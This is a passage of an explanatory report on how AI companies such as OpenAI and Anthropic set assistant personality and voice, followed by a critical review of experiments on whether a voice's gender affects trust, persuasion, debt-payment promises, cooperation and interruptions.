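The people in charge of personality at OpenAI have changed repeatedly. In August 2025, chief research officer Mark Chen told staff in a memo that the Model Behavior team, about 14 researchers, would join the much larger Post Training group, which refines models after their initial training (*OpenAI reorganizes research team behind ChatGPT’s personality*, TechCrunch, republished by Ammon News). The team would report to Max Schwarzer, the head of Post Training, while Jang left to start OAI Labs, a group that invents new ways for people to work with AI (*OpenAI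 merges Model Behavior team into Post Training*, TechBriefly, 2025). An OpenAI spokesperson confirmed the move. By 2026, the company was recruiting for personality work within a group called Agent Post-Training.

In July 2026, OpenAI reorganized its safety staff to report to Mia Glaese, now vice president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, is leaving. Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* quotes Chen as saying that safety work should have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches. The Next Web notes that this was the second time in under two years that OpenAI had placed its safety organization under a research leader.

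These moves have put personality and safety closer together in the organization, since both are now part of research. That could give safety staff a say while a persona is still in training, when it is easy to change. It could also make the same managers responsible for both how much people like the model and how safe it is. Press reports about memos can't show which of these happened, or which team would get its way if the personality team wanted a warmer voice and the safety team objected.

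### The written rules

OpenAI's Model Spec, first published in 2024, is a public document that sets out how the company's models should behave. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), anyone in the company may comment on it or propose a change, and dozens of employees have contributed text. Staff from research, product, safety, policy, legal and communications, among others, give input. Final approval comes from "a broad set of cross-functional stakeholders", whom OpenAI does not name. In principle, then, adding a sentence about warmth to the Spec requires more people's consent than choosing the voice called Sky did in 2023.

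The Spec's rules differ in how easily developers and users can override them. Neither can override the hard rules, such as the ones against helping to build a bomb. They can override defaults such as truthfulness and objectivity, but only with an explicit instruction. Tone and style are the easiest to change, because the model may adapt them without being asked. For example, if a user opens with "yooooooooo", the model can drop its professional manner and reply just as casually.

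Until recently the Spec described the default personality in some detail. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* described one early version's default style as "warm, empathetic, and helpful". In the version of October 27, OpenAI (2025) devoted whole sections to being warm and being curious. OpenAI wanted the assistant to be frank and friendly without becoming "saccharine" or lapsing into "therapy speak", and to sound like "a colleague, rather than a close personal friend". It also ruled out unsolicited personal remarks, giving the example of an assistant that answers a question about the weather by saying the day is perfect for someone with the user's "sense of style". The hoodie compliment in the 2024 demonstration was similar, though OpenAI has not linked the rule to it.

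The 2025 version also had rules for speech. The assistant should speak in any accent a user requests without caricaturing it, should not change its way of speaking unprompted, and should sound "contextually emotive", as a human speaker would. In an example about gendered presentation, a user has asked for an old lady's voice and then wants the assistant to rephrase a question in "a more intelligent way". The correct response is to keep the old lady's voice and choose more formal words, and the incorrect one is to switch to a male voice. Someone at OpenAI had presumably seen a model do this, or thought it likely enough to need a rule.

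This example covers what happens once a conversation has started. The default voice and the number of female-sounding voices on the menu are product decisions, and OpenAI says the Spec describes the model rather than the entire product. The broad group that approves the Spec may therefore never vote on the default voice.

On October 29, 2026, OpenAI reorganized its Model Spec around five values. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* lists them as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. It also explains that models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that OpenAI retired most of the detailed style guidance because style should now adapt to what people prefer. A new section covers how the model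 should use past conversations and memories to work out those preferences. The model still should not take a side merely because it thinks the user would like to hear it, though it may argue for one side if a user asks it to. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, adds that OpenAI is asking the public where they disagree with the new balance.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, compared the old and new versions of the Model Spec line by line in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026). He found them similar in substance but objected to the loss of "kindness", "love humanity" and "be curious". He argued that OpenAI was wrong to classify these as style and then drop them.

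He has a point about kindness, which affects what a model does as well as how it sounds. Warmth of tone is a harder case. OpenAI's reason for letting style adapt makes sense for a user who finds a cheerful assistant grating, since that user loses nothing if it calms down. But many people never state a preference, and a new user has no history for the model to learn from, so the model needs a default manner. The job advertisement shows that OpenAI still trains one on purpose, though the company now describes less of it in public. Before the change, a critic could compare ChatGPT's behavior with a published paragraph on warmth. Now more of the decision depends on training data and internal tests, which only OpenAI can see.

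Even when it was detailed, OpenAI's Model Spec never reliably described the behavior users got. OpenAI usually writes it to be up to three months ahead of its current models, and acknowledges that training can teach behavior that contradicts it.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has a comparable document called a constitution. Mowshowitz writes that OpenAI's values are still "principles and rules of action", while Claude's constitution puts more emphasis on character and virtue, and he thinks the October update increased the difference. The philosopher Amanda Askell leads Anthropic's work on Claude's character and was the main author of the constitution that the company published in January 2026. That document lists traits that Anthropic hopes Claude will have, including curiosity, warmth and directness. Claude may change its tone or play a persona that a business has written,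 but its underlying values are supposed to stay the same.

In 2024, Anthropic described its method for training character, which it first used on Claude 3. Researchers write down the traits they want. The model then writes user messages relevant to a trait, drafts several answers to each message, and ranks the answers by how well they fit. The rankings become training data. The model produces all of this material, but people choose the traits and check how each one affects the model's behavior.

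The two approaches could lead to different results in a voice product. If a user says in a flat voice that she has failed an exam, a rule about tone might lead the model to lower its energy and express sympathy. A model trained to be warm should do something similar without a specific rule, but its developer has less control over how it expresses sympathy, such as with a sigh or a softer voice. The difference is one of degree, since OpenAI also trains for judgment and Anthropic also writes rules. Neither document specifies whether the model should have a man's or a woman's voice.

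### When the customer makes the choice

Developers also sell access to their voice models through an API, which lets another company's software use the model. That company then makes the decisions about voice and persona that OpenAI's casting directors, executives and behavior staff made for ChatGPT.

Yelp uses OpenAI's GPT-Live to answer phone calls about restaurant reservations and food orders. Other customers have built a language tutor and a service that talks to patients about their appointments. In OpenAI's launch announcement, Yelp reports that the system handles calls better and that callers speak in fuller sentences. Speak, which makes the language tutor, reports that it interrupted learners almost 80 percent less often than earlier systems had. The health-care customer says it removed 23,000 lines of code. OpenAI selected these quotations for marketing, so they may not cover everything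 its customers measure. They do suggest what a business considers when it chooses a voice model, and none of them addresses whether callers believe the agent too readily.

OpenAI keeps some control by deciding which voices are in the catalog and which businesses are eligible for a custom one. According to Newsroom America's summary of the current Spec, OpenAI sets the limits, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work within what OpenAI and the developer allow.

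In practice this ranking favors the business over the caller. For example, a dental clinic might buy a phone agent from a software company. The software company has written a prompt for "Molly", a cheerful receptionist who never rushes, and the clinic has picked a young female voice from a list of six. A man with a toothache calls and wants her to get to the point. The model could speed up in response to his impatience if the prompt didn't mention pace, but since the prompt specifies that Molly never rushes, the model should normally keep to that, even if he asks it to hurry.

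Several parties helped decide how Molly sounds, and each knows only part of what matters. OpenAI can test the voice and the model, but not every persona that customers will write. The software company knows its prompt, but perhaps not much about the people who call dentists. The clinic knows its patients, but it may have spent only five minutes on the voice. Callers aren't offered a choice of voice.

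Voice libraries also let customers, rather than the developer, choose the voice. On ElevenLabs, for instance, people can offer synthetic copies of their own voices for others to use, and customers can filter the catalog by gender, age and accent. Customers can also connect the voice to another company's language model and write the persona themselves. OpenAI's casting directors worked from written criteria and compared hundreds of actors reading the same script, but a library customer who wants a friendly receptionist may just filter for female voices and take the first one that sounds pleasant.

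## Does the gender of a voice change how much people trust it?

A customer who filters a voice library for female voices may assume that callers will trust a woman's voice more. Research on the question goes back to Nass, Moon and Green (1997), who tested whether a voice alone could make people apply gender stereotypes to a computer. Forty participants used computers that spoke in male or female voices and gave no other hint of gender. As tutors, the computers presented facts about computers and about love and relationships, such as "The more wire a computer has, the more slowly it runs." They also acted as evaluators.

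The researchers found all three stereotypes they tested for. People thought the male voice more informative about computers and the female voice more informative about relationships, and they rated female evaluators as less competent and less friendly than male ones. But when a computer only taught, its gender made no difference to how competent or friendly it seemed. Even the founding experiment did not show that people trust one gender more in general. It measured how knowledgeable, competent and friendly a computer seemed, which is close to trust but not the same. It also had only 40 participants, a small basis for concluding that the tendency to stereotype machines is "extremely powerful".

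*Voice accentedness, but not gender, affects social responses to a computer tutor* (Jones and Zellou, 2024) reports an updated version of an earlier experiment, with 85 undergraduates and an app called TutorBot. Each student heard a male synthetic voice give ten facts on one topic and a female one give ten on another, then rated each tutor from 0 to 100. The voice's gender had no significant effect on how competent, knowledgeable, helpful or likable the tutor seemed, or on how well the students remembered the facts. Students who heard Spanish-accented voices rated the tutors as less competent, knowledgeable and helpful, but remembered just as much.

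This null result does not rule out a modest stereotype effect. Each student heard either two pairings that fitted the stereotypes or two that went against them, so the test of the 1997 finding compared one half of a small sample with the other. The ratings of competence and helpfulness differed in the direction Nass and colleagues would have predicted, but the differences were not statistically significant (p = 0.11 and 0.08).

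### A small effect in medical advice

Medical advice is a harder test of trust, because the listener risks something by following it. *Investigating How Perceived Voice Assistant Gender and Age Impact User Trust* (Goodman, 2024) studied 150 people in the United States, about half of them students and half aged 65 or over. Participants read descriptions of patients' symptoms with three possible diagnoses. A voice assistant then picked one diagnosis and recommended immediate care, an appointment or self-care. Each participant heard four assistants, each on six cases, and rated how much they trusted each assistant.

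Goodman made the four assistants from two of Amazon's stock voices, Matthew and Ruth. To make the older versions, she slowed the speech by 15 percent, lowered the pitch by 12 percent and added a slight wobble. More than 90 percent of listeners identified the intended gender of every voice. The age effect was weaker. On average, listeners thought the "older" man sounded 43 and the "older" woman 39. Just over half the participants also left comments about the voices, and two people sorted these comments into themes.

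| Assistant | Average trust (out of 5) | Comments calling it human-like | Comments calling it artificial | Comments calling it comforting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Younger male | 3.29 | 7 | 7 | 9 |
| Older female | 3.24 | 0 | 12 | 9 |
| Younger female | 3.19 | 1 | 13 | 0 |
| Older male | 3.18 | 0 | 11 | 5 |

People trusted the younger male voice significantly more than the younger female and older male ones, but voice explained only 2 percent of the variation in trust. Very little of that can be due to gender. The two male voices together average 0.02 points more than the two female ones, and making Matthew sound older lowered trust slightly more than replacing him with Ruth would have. Each voice also had its own six cases. Goodman balanced these for urgency, but they described different illnesses, which could have slightly raised or lowered trust in a voice.

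Goodman had expected, with good reason, that people would trust the female voices more. National Geographic describes an earlier study, co-authored by her supervisor Chris Mayhorn, in which people trusted a female voice more for advice about medication and thought it more benevolent. Results conflict even for simpler ratings such as competence. Ernst and Herm-Stapelberg found that people liked a female-voiced assistant more but thought it less competent, according to Jones and Zellou. Dong, Lawson and colleagues (2020), in *Female Voice Agents in Fully Autonomous Vehicles*, found that people thought female voices more likeable and more competent, but only 20 people took part.

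### Do people trust a gender-ambiguous voice less?

People could plausibly trust a gender-ambiguous voice either more or less than a male or female one. If listeners infer its gender from the topic, hearing a man when it talks about engines and a woman when it talks about love, the voice would always seem to suit the subject and they might trust it more. But a voice whose gender is hard to identify takes more mental effort to process, which psychologists call disfluency, and people tend to judge things less favorably when they are harder to process.

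*Trust in gendered voice assistants*, from the Technical University of Dresden, tested these ideas with 343 people. It appears to describe the same experiment as Mooshammer and Etzrodt, who found, as mentioned earlier, that few listeners placed an ambiguous German voice at the midpoint. Participants heard an assistant called Kim, a name that Germans give to both boys and girls. Kim had a male, female or ambiguous voice and told them a fact about airplanes (the "male" topic), love (the "female" one) or penguins (the neutral one). Each person heard only one of the nine combinations of voice and topic, with about 38 people in each group.

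*Trust in gendered voice assistants* found that people rated the gender-ambiguous voice lower than the male and female voices on several aspects of trust. This favored the disfluency explanation, in which people trust a voice less when it is harder to process. Listeners who decided that the ambiguous voice was a man or a woman did not necessarily respond to it as they would to a clearly male or female voice. The gap was small on a related measure, a five-point scale of traits to do with getting tasks done, for which Mooshammer and Etzrodt report averages of 2.97 for the ambiguous voice, 3.21 for the male one and 3.25 for the female one.

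The study gave only weak support to the idea that the topic affects which gender people hear in a voice. The researchers assigned Kim's topic at random, and it had no significant effect on whether people heard the ambiguous voice as male or female. People who thought their topic was feminine did tend to hear a more female voice, which Mooshammer and Etzrodt take as a sign that stereotypes about the topic shaped what people heard. But participants rated the topic after hearing the voice, so hearing a female voice may have made the topic seem more feminine.

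The experiment took place in May and June 2020, almost two years before Apple gave Siri an ambiguous voice, so few participants had probably heard an assistant like Kim. Some of the distrust may fade as such voices become familiar. For now, a company that adopts one should probably expect the average user to trust it somewhat less at first.

### Should a voice fit its job or its listener?

Two theories make different predictions about which voices people will trust. According to role congruity, people trust a voice more when the speaker's apparent gender matches what they expect in a given role, so anyone who thinks of car repair as men's work should trust a male voice more on the subject. According to similarity-attraction, people favor those who resemble them, so men should trust male voices more and women should trust female voices more, whatever the subject.

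The theories often predict the same thing, as the table shows for listeners who hold traditional views about both subjects.

| Listener | Subject | More trusted voice under role congruity | More trusted voice under similarity-attraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man | Car repair | Male | Male |
| Woman | Car repair | Male | Female |
| Man | Relationships | Female | Male |
| Woman | Relationships | Female | Female |

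Researchers therefore can't use a car repair experiment with only male participants to tell the theories apart. They need women's reactions to advice about cars, or men's reactions to advice about relationships.

Zhang, Yang and Robert (2025), in *Artificial intelligence voice gender, gender role congruity, and trust in automated vehicles*, found that both theories were partly right about self-driving cars. A voice of the user's own gender raised trust more when it also fitted the role people expected, so similarity alone does not explain the effect. The pattern held for both cognitive trust, the belief that the car is capable and reliable, and affective trust, an emotional bond with it.

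The University of Michigan's *Sound familiar?* (2025) summarizes a related paper in which the same team reported a similar pattern. More than 300 American drivers watched six short videos in which a self-driving car explained its actions. A voice that matched the driver's gender but not the expected role raised emotional trust more than confidence in the car's abilities. That would be a problem for a carmaker, since passengers could warm to the voice without thinking the car any safer. But the drivers watched the videos at home, where a driving mistake could not hurt them.

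Other experiments have found no benefit from matching the voice's gender to the user's. Reinkemeier and Gnewuch (2022) gave 380 people a shopping scenario with voice assistants that differed in personality and gender. People trusted an assistant more when its personality matched theirs, but matching gender made no significant difference. In Goodman's medical experiment, sharing the voice's gender and rough age group did not predict trust either.

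One result contradicts both theories. In an experiment with a spoken finance coach, *Do Men Have No Need for "Feminist" Artificial Intelligence?* reports that both men and women responded best to a female voice. Similarity-attraction predicts that men would prefer a male voice, and so does role congruity if people see money as a male subject. Men preferred a less assertive female coach, while women tended to prefer a more assertive one. The researchers measured how well the coach met users' psychological needs, so people might still have trusted a male coach more. But the result suggests that how people respond to a female voice depends partly on how it behaves.

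Similarity may matter more when it goes beyond gender. Goodman asked people how similar each assistant seemed to them, and their answers explained between 13 and 21 percent of the variation in trust, many times more than the choice of voice did. Scimex's *We're more likely to trust an AI voice that sounds like us* describes online experiments in which people rated AI voices that resembled their own as more trustworthy and likeable. A voice like one's own usually has the same gender, but it also shares an accent, pace and pronunciation, and gender may be a crude proxy for all of these.

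Goodman's figures don't show that similarity causes trust, because people who already trust a voice may decide that it is like them. Hackney and colleagues found a hint of this in the experiment with introverted and extroverted voices. Although they assigned the voices at random, more extroverted men tended to perceive the first voice they heard as more extroverted. The correlation was only 0.15, and it did not appear in the much smaller group of women. It also disappeared with the second voice, which people seemed to compare with the first one instead.

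Listeners don't always place the most trust in speakers who resemble them. Maltezou-Papastylianou cites a study in which Singaporean Chinese listeners trusted speakers from mainland China more than speakers from their own group.

### How one pleasant recording can pass for a gender effect

Many of these experiments use one male voice and one female voice. Listeners may therefore be reacting to other differences between the two voices, and statistical analysis cannot separate this from a reaction to gender.

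Suppose gender has no effect on trust. A team compares one female voice, Anna, with one male voice, Ben. Anna's actor was relaxed and had a good microphone, which raised her ratings by 0.3 points on a five-point trust scale. Ben's actor was tired, which lowered his by 0.1. The team plays each voice to 200 people, whose ratings have a standard deviation of 0.7. Anna's average rating is about 0.4 points higher than Ben's. The standard error, the amount by which such a difference would typically vary by chance, is only 0.07, so the result is highly significant. The team has learned only that people trust Anna more than Ben, but it concludes that people trust female voices more.

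The difference the team observes has three parts:

observed difference = effect of gender + (Anna's quirks − Ben's quirks) + chance differences between listeners

When a study compares one man's voice with one woman's, adding listeners reduces the error from sampling listeners, but not the error from differences between the two voices that are unrelated to gender. If the team has mistaken such a difference for an effect of gender, doubling the number of listeners would make it more certain of the wrong conclusion. Reducing that error requires more voices. If voices typically differ from one another by 0.2 points for reasons other than gender, a comparison of one man with one woman will typically be off by about 0.28 points. With ten of each, the error falls to about 0.09. Another team that happened to pick a pleasant man and a dull woman would find the opposite of the first, and both teams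 could publish their results.

Goodman's results may also reflect a difference in voice quality rather than gender. She argues that differences between the stock voices are unlikely to explain her results, because both male assistants were made from Matthew and both female ones from Ruth. That supports her comparison of older and younger versions, but every comparison of male and female still compares Matthew with Ruth. Listeners called the younger Matthew human-like seven times and the younger Ruth once, though the software had changed both voices in the same way. Goodman suggests that sounding less artificial may have helped the younger Matthew. Only a minority of listeners commented on any one theme, but their comments fit a difference in voice quality at least as well as a difference in gender.

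Deng, Zhang and Guo (2024), in *Do People Trust Female more than Male as a Voice Assistant?*, found the reverse with 120 people who listened to health information. The female voice seemed more human, which made the information more credible. The two experiments suggest that people trust whichever voice sounds more human, which was the male voice in one and the female voice in the other. This would explain why the results disagree, but it is a guess from two studies.

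The quirk in Hackney and colleagues' experiment may have been an accent. They had only 11 usable recordings to choose from, and the introverted man they picked sounded noticeably Southern.

The Dresden researchers avoided differences between speakers by making all of Kim's voices from a single synthetic one. They shifted its pitch and formants with software and tested the versions on listeners before choosing three. This is an improvement, but the software can leave traces in the sound, and some versions needed more alteration than others. If the ambiguous version sounded slightly unnatural, that could explain some of listeners' distrust of it.

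### Other reasons the results conflict

Researchers also define trust differently, and their results can depend on which part of it they ask about. In Dresden, people thought the male voice was particularly secure and the female voice was more competent. If the same listeners had been asked only about security, the study would have reported an advantage for the male voice. Nearly all of these measures also come from questionnaires rather than from what people did.

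Study participants usually hear a voice for a few minutes at most. That is enough for a first impression, since listeners begin to judge a speaker's trustworthiness within a second, but people who own an assistant also learn how often it is right. Goodman describes an earlier experiment in which assistants of varying accuracy gave diabetes advice, using pictures with text rather than voices. People trusted the male figures more, but only when the advice was right 70 percent of the time for older-looking figures and 45 percent of the time for younger-looking ones. Gender may therefore matter most when people have reason to doubt an assistant's advice.

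Small samples also make the evidence harder to interpret. The gap between Goodman's younger male and female voices was about 0.15 standard deviations. Reliably detecting a gap that small would take roughly 700 people per voice if each person heard only one. Goodman used 150 people, which was enough because each of them heard all four voices. With separate groups of 60, a difference has to reach about 0.36 standard deviations to count as significant, so any small study that finds a gender effect will probably exaggerate it.

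Reviews of the research haven't settled whether a voice's gender affects trust. Maltezou-Papastylianou, Scherer and Paulmann, in *How do voice acoustics affect the perceived trustworthiness of a speaker?*, searched five databases for studies published up to January 2024, covering both human and synthetic voices. They concluded that studying a single feature, such as pitch, often gives inconclusive results, and that researchers learn more by considering several features together, along with the situation. Goodman, for example, cites one experiment in which listeners found women's voices more trustworthy and another, with speech played backwards, in which they favored low-pitched voices.

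No meta-analysis seems to have isolated the effect of a voice's gender on trust, though Xu (2023) pooled studies of how social cues affect trust in robots. Pooling would be especially useful for voice gender because experiments could use different voices, whose quirks would begin to cancel out. It would work less well if researchers kept choosing the same voices, as when Jones and Zellou used the voice Matthew for their American male tutor and Goodman used it for both male assistants.

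## Does the gender of a voice change what people do?

A company that wants callers to pay a bill or heed a warning needs to know how they will act. Fewer experiments measure behavior than trust, but some behavior experiments are far larger than the trust studies because software can now phone thousands of people and talk with each of them.

### Political persuasion by phone

Researchers at Brigham Young University had 4,300 people talk by phone with AI agents that tried to change their views on an assigned political topic. Every agent used the same prompt, and the researchers randomly gave it a male-sounding or female-sounding voice. As they report in *The Sound of Persuasion*, the voice's gender had no overall effect on how persuasive the agents were. But agents with female voices, unlike those with male voices, were less persuasive when they took positions that clashed with gender stereotypes.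 Role congruity theory would explain the result for female voices, though in its simplest form it predicts the same for male voices.

The result is informative because the prompt was identical for both voices. Preece explains in *Gender, Political Persuasion, and Generative AI* that earlier research consistently found gender gaps in political persuasion but could not explain them, because men and women tend to differ in how they argue as well as in how they sound. If a man changes more minds than a woman while canvassing for the same cause, his deeper voice may have given him authority, or he may have used different arguments. Recording them both reading the same script would rule out the second explanation, but a recording can't respond to a listener's objections. An AI agent can, while following the same instructions in either voice.

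A model given the same prompt may say different things in a male and a female voice. If people interrupt the female voice more, for example, its replies will change too. The voice caused that change, so it belongs in the result. It would be more of a problem if the model itself argued more timidly when it spoke as a woman, which could happen with a system that generates words and sound together. The researchers would then be comparing two styles of argument again. Comparing the transcripts would reveal this.

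A study that finds no overall effect can also miss a real penalty on some positions. Suppose the agents shift people's opinions on a 100-point scale, with a standard deviation of 20 points. Female voices shift opinions 3 points less than male voices on the clashing positions, which are a quarter of the total, and do equally well on the rest. Their average shift is then 0.75 points smaller. With 2,150 people per voice, the standard error of the comparison is about 0.6 points, so the researchers would probably not detect an overall difference. A campaign that used a female voice for one of the clashing positions would still lose the 3 points.

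Liu's *Gendered Science Communication*, a survey experiment with 645 Americans, also found no overall difference. Male and female speakers who delivered the same message about climate change were similarly effective at changing beliefs, whatever the pitch of their voices.

Both experiments measured opinions, which can change without a change in behavior. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) cites research from other fields in which effects on attitudes and behavior did not always match. Participants in its own experiments were therefore asked to sign real petitions, but the experiments used several AI models and did not compare voices. *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), a spoken debate experiment, varied the AI's stance on feminism and did not compare voices either.

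### Promises to pay

Debt collection is a closer test of compliance because the agent asks the listener to pay money. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Does Bot Gender Matter?*, analyzed 5,136 calls that AI agents in China made to credit card customers a day or two after a missed payment. The agent stated the amount due, explained the consequences of not paying and asked whether the customer would pay, and about 52 percent promised to.

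Using a female voice instead of a male one made the odds of a customer promising to pay 28.3 percent higher. Odds are the number of people who say yes divided by the number who say no, so the change in the share of customers who promised was smaller, from roughly 48 percent with a male voice to 54 percent with a female one.

Guo and colleagues think female voices worked better because they made the calls less tense. In about 9 percent of calls, the customer talked over the agent in more than 85 percent of the exchanges. A female voice cut the odds of this by about 29 percent, and the odds that the customer used negative words by about 24 percent. Female voices had a larger advantage in getting promises on weekdays, when the researchers assumed people were more stressed, and with customers who were uncooperative from the start.

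However, nobody assigned the voices at random, so the choice could depend on a designer's preference or on the type of business. To limit this problem, the researchers used only six lines of business that had tried both genders with the same script, and they compared similar customers. That deals with the most obvious biases, but the small number of voices is still a weakness. The data contained 20 combinations of a voice and a line of business, and 15 of those had fewer than 300 calls each. One unusually good female voice could therefore account for much of the difference, just as the relaxed actor did in the example of Anna and Ben. Guo and colleagues also had data only on who promised to pay, not on who paid, though the client companies told them that promises were a good guide.

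Randomized calls provide less support for a female advantage. *The AI Voice Assortment Problem* (Jia, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports five field experiments with 123,946 calls in which a chatbot tried to persuade customers. The voice's gender mattered only in combination with its emotional tone, and its apparent age had no overall effect. Gentle and stern tones both did better than a coquettish one. The results also varied with the customer's gender, the product's price, the level of the city and whether the call came on a weekend. Some differences between such small categories will be due to chance, but the sample should have been large enough to detect any sizable overall advantage for one gender.

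Tone may explain why the two studies disagree. Guo and colleagues describe some of the female voices in their data as "sweet and gentle". If the male voices were brisker, part of the apparent effect of gender would be due to gentleness, and a gentle male voice might have obtained as many promises.

Companies have begun to run such tests themselves. *Sorry now pay me*, by the vendor Salient, describes a trial of five voices on 6,600 payment collection calls with an identical script. The winner, by "double digits", was a woman in her mid-twenties who sounded slightly apologetic. The piece is marketing, and the trial can't show that gender mattered, because the voices also differed in age and tone. Salient could still choose a voice without knowing which of these made the difference.

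### Shopping and donations

The effects are harder to find when less is at stake. Pias, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Perceived Tone, Age, and Gender on Voice Assistant Persuasiveness*, asked 335 people to imagine checking product reviews with a voice assistant. Each person heard short reviews of household products in one type of voice, rated how likely they were to buy each product, and afterwards rated how convincing the voice was. The middle-aged man's voice and the younger woman's voice were each rated about 0.4 standard deviations more convincing than the middle-aged woman's.

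The experiment asked people what they would buy, but nobody spent any money. The combination of a voice's age and gender had no significant direct effect on their answers. Pias and colleagues argue for an indirect effect, in which the right combination makes a voice more convincing and this makes people more likely to buy. Random assignment supports the first step, but the link between finding a voice convincing and wanting to buy is only a correlation. People who had already decided to follow a review may have judged its voice convincing as a result.

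People did spend money in an older experiment at Boston's Museum of Science. In the MIT Media Lab's *Persuasive Robotics* (Siegel, Breazeal and Norton, 2009), more than 300 visitors met a humanoid robot that made a persuasive appeal and then asked for a donation. The robot looked androgynous, and the researchers made it male or female by changing its voice. They measured compliance by how much each visitor gave.

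Men were more likely to donate to the female robot, while women showed little preference. The visitors also tended to rate a robot of the opposite sex as more credible, trustworthy and engaging, the reverse of what similarity-attraction predicts. People were also more likely to donate if others had seen them shake the robot's hand. The size of the effect may not be the same for a phone assistant, which has no hand to shake and is usually used without an audience.

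In the Chinese debt calls, the female voice's advantage was also larger with male customers, though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.051). Four-fifths of the customers were men, so the overall figure of 28.3 percent mostly describes how men responded. Guo and colleagues mention research in which men were more generous when a woman was watching, and suggest that a female voice may have a similar effect.

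The effect of a voice's gender may also depend on how much power the listener has. Hospitality Net's *Gender Characteristics of Service Robots Can Influence Customer Decisions* reports that the gender of service robots mainly affected customers with a low sense of power, who were swayed by "male" robots. Debtors also have little power over a collector, yet they promised more to female voices. These findings may not conflict, because the robots and the collectors made different requests, and the second robot experiment conveyed gender through a face on a screen. But a company couldn't infer from either finding which voice would work for its own customers.

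### Warnings in a cockpit

People in aviation have long believed that a woman's voice is easier to pick out of radio chatter. Robert Arrabito, a scientist at the Canadian defense ministry's research agency, tested this by having people identify spoken warnings while they did a visual task. A male and a female actor recorded each warning in a monotone, an urgent tone and a whisper.

Defence Research and Development Canada's *Defence researches audio warning in the cockpit* (2016) summarizes two experiments. In a quiet room, listeners responded fastest to monotone and urgent warnings, and the speaker's sex made no difference. Against a babble of voices meant to resemble cockpit radio, both male and female listeners identified the male speaker's monotone and urgent warnings fastest and most accurately.

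Arrabito said that one study doesn't justify a general rule about which voice is better. The study used only one actor of each sex, and the man may simply have spoken more clearly. The experiments also measured how well people recognized warnings, but a pilot must also act on a warning such as "pull up." The lesson for carmakers is to test a warning voice against the sounds drivers will hear, such as passengers talking, because the difference between the voices would not have shown up in a quiet laboratory.

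### Cooperation with a "female" bot

Another experiment measured whether people would cooperate with an AI at some risk to themselves. In *AI's assigned gender affects human-AI cooperation* (Bazazi, Karpus and Yasseri, 2024, later published in *iScience*), 402 people in Britain played the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing what the other will do. Each player got 70 points if both cooperated and 30 if both defected. A player who defected while the other cooperated got 100. The points determined a cash bonus.

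Each participant played once with each of eight partners. The researchers labeled each partner as human or AI, and as male, female, non-binary or not identifying with a gender. The partners were fictitious, and a computer chose their moves at random. The table shows how often participants cooperated.

| Partner's gender label | Labeled human | Labeled AI |
|---|---|---|
| Female | 62.2% | 55.0% |
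| Non-binary | 52.5% | 47.5% |
| No gender | 49.0% | 48.5% |
| Male | 39.1% | 40.3% |

The gap of nearly 15 percentage points in cooperation with "female" and "male" AI is large compared with most results in this field. Women cooperated with female AI 61 percent of the time and male AI 44 percent, while the figures for men were 48 and 36 percent. Both women and men therefore responded more to female partners, whereas at the museum only men did.

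Participants also predicted what each partner would do, which gives some idea of why they defected. Someone who defects while expecting cooperation is exploiting the partner, while someone who defects expecting the partner to do the same may only be protecting themselves. Across human and AI partners, people exploited a female partner in about 20 percent of rounds and a male one in about 11 percent. They defected out of distrust in about 21 percent of rounds with female partners and 49 percent with male ones. People expected "female" partners to be nice, which led some to cooperate and others to take advantage.

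In a summary of the published version, Bazazi and colleagues write that people exploited female AI and distrusted male AI more than they did humans given the same gender labels. The preprint's results support the claim about exploitation. But in the preprint, people defected out of distrust most often against male humans, and they cooperated with male humans and male AI at almost the same rate.

The researchers also conclude that giving an AI a gender can increase cooperation, based on earlier studies in which people cooperated less with genderless machines than with humans. Their own figures don't show such a gain. Cooperation with male and female AI averaged just under 48 percent, about the same as with AI that had no gender. The female label raised cooperation, and the male label lowered it by a similar amount.

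However, participants read a label rather than hearing a voice. The word "female" stayed on the screen while they chose, and the researchers had told them that each bot had to "identify" with a gender after its training, so few can have missed that the experiment was about gender. A voice also conveys age, mood and accent, and someone asking for a recipe may not think about its gender at all. On the other hand, a voice is present in every sentence of a long conversation, so its gender could also have more influence than a label. The experiment shows that people apply expectations about men and women to an AI when its gender is pointed out to them, but the 15-point gap isn't a reliable guide to how they would respond to a voice.

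### Interruptions and apologies

UNESCO was more concerned with how people treat female assistants than with whether people obey them. Mahmood and Huang (2023), in *Gender Biases in Error Mitigation by Voice Assistants*, observed this treatment directly with 21 women and 19 men. Each participant ordered shopping from six assistants on a smart speaker, which an experimenter secretly operated from behind a partition. The voices were feminine, masculine or ambiguous. Each assistant misheard one item, such as hearing "flour" as "flower", then fixed the mistake and either apologized or offered a $10 credit.

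Men interrupted the assistant during its error in 19.8 percent of trials and women in 9.6 percent. The assistant's gender made no significant difference, so there was no clear sign that men singled out female voices. With so few participants, the size of the gap is very uncertain, and men's odds of interrupting could have been anywhere from 10 percent higher than women's to nearly five times as high.

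The feminine voice drew more smiles, laughs and other visible reactions from men. In tasks where the assistant apologized, men reacted 1.47 times on average to the feminine voice and 0.61 times to the masculine one. Mahmood and Huang reasonably call this more social behavior, but it isn't necessarily kinder, since the reactions they counted included shaking the head and throwing up the hands in confusion. A few expressive people could also move these averages a lot, since one participant laughed 13 times at the apologetic assistants.

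Mahmood and Huang suggest that an ambiguous voice could reduce such biases. The ambiguous voice they used was a poor test of this idea, because participants rated it as fairly masculine, at 3.93 on a scale from 1 (feminine) to 5 (masculine), and as the most robotic of the three voices.

Together with the debt calls and the game, these results complicate UNESCO's account. Chinese debtors were less likely to talk constantly over a female voice, and Americans in a laboratory interrupted male and female voices about equally. But people in the British game were more willing to exploit a partner labeled female. A company that counts only insults and interruptions could therefore miss people who are polite to an assistant but still take advantage of it. None of these experiments measured how participants treated women afterwards.

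### What could a developer gain by picking a gender?

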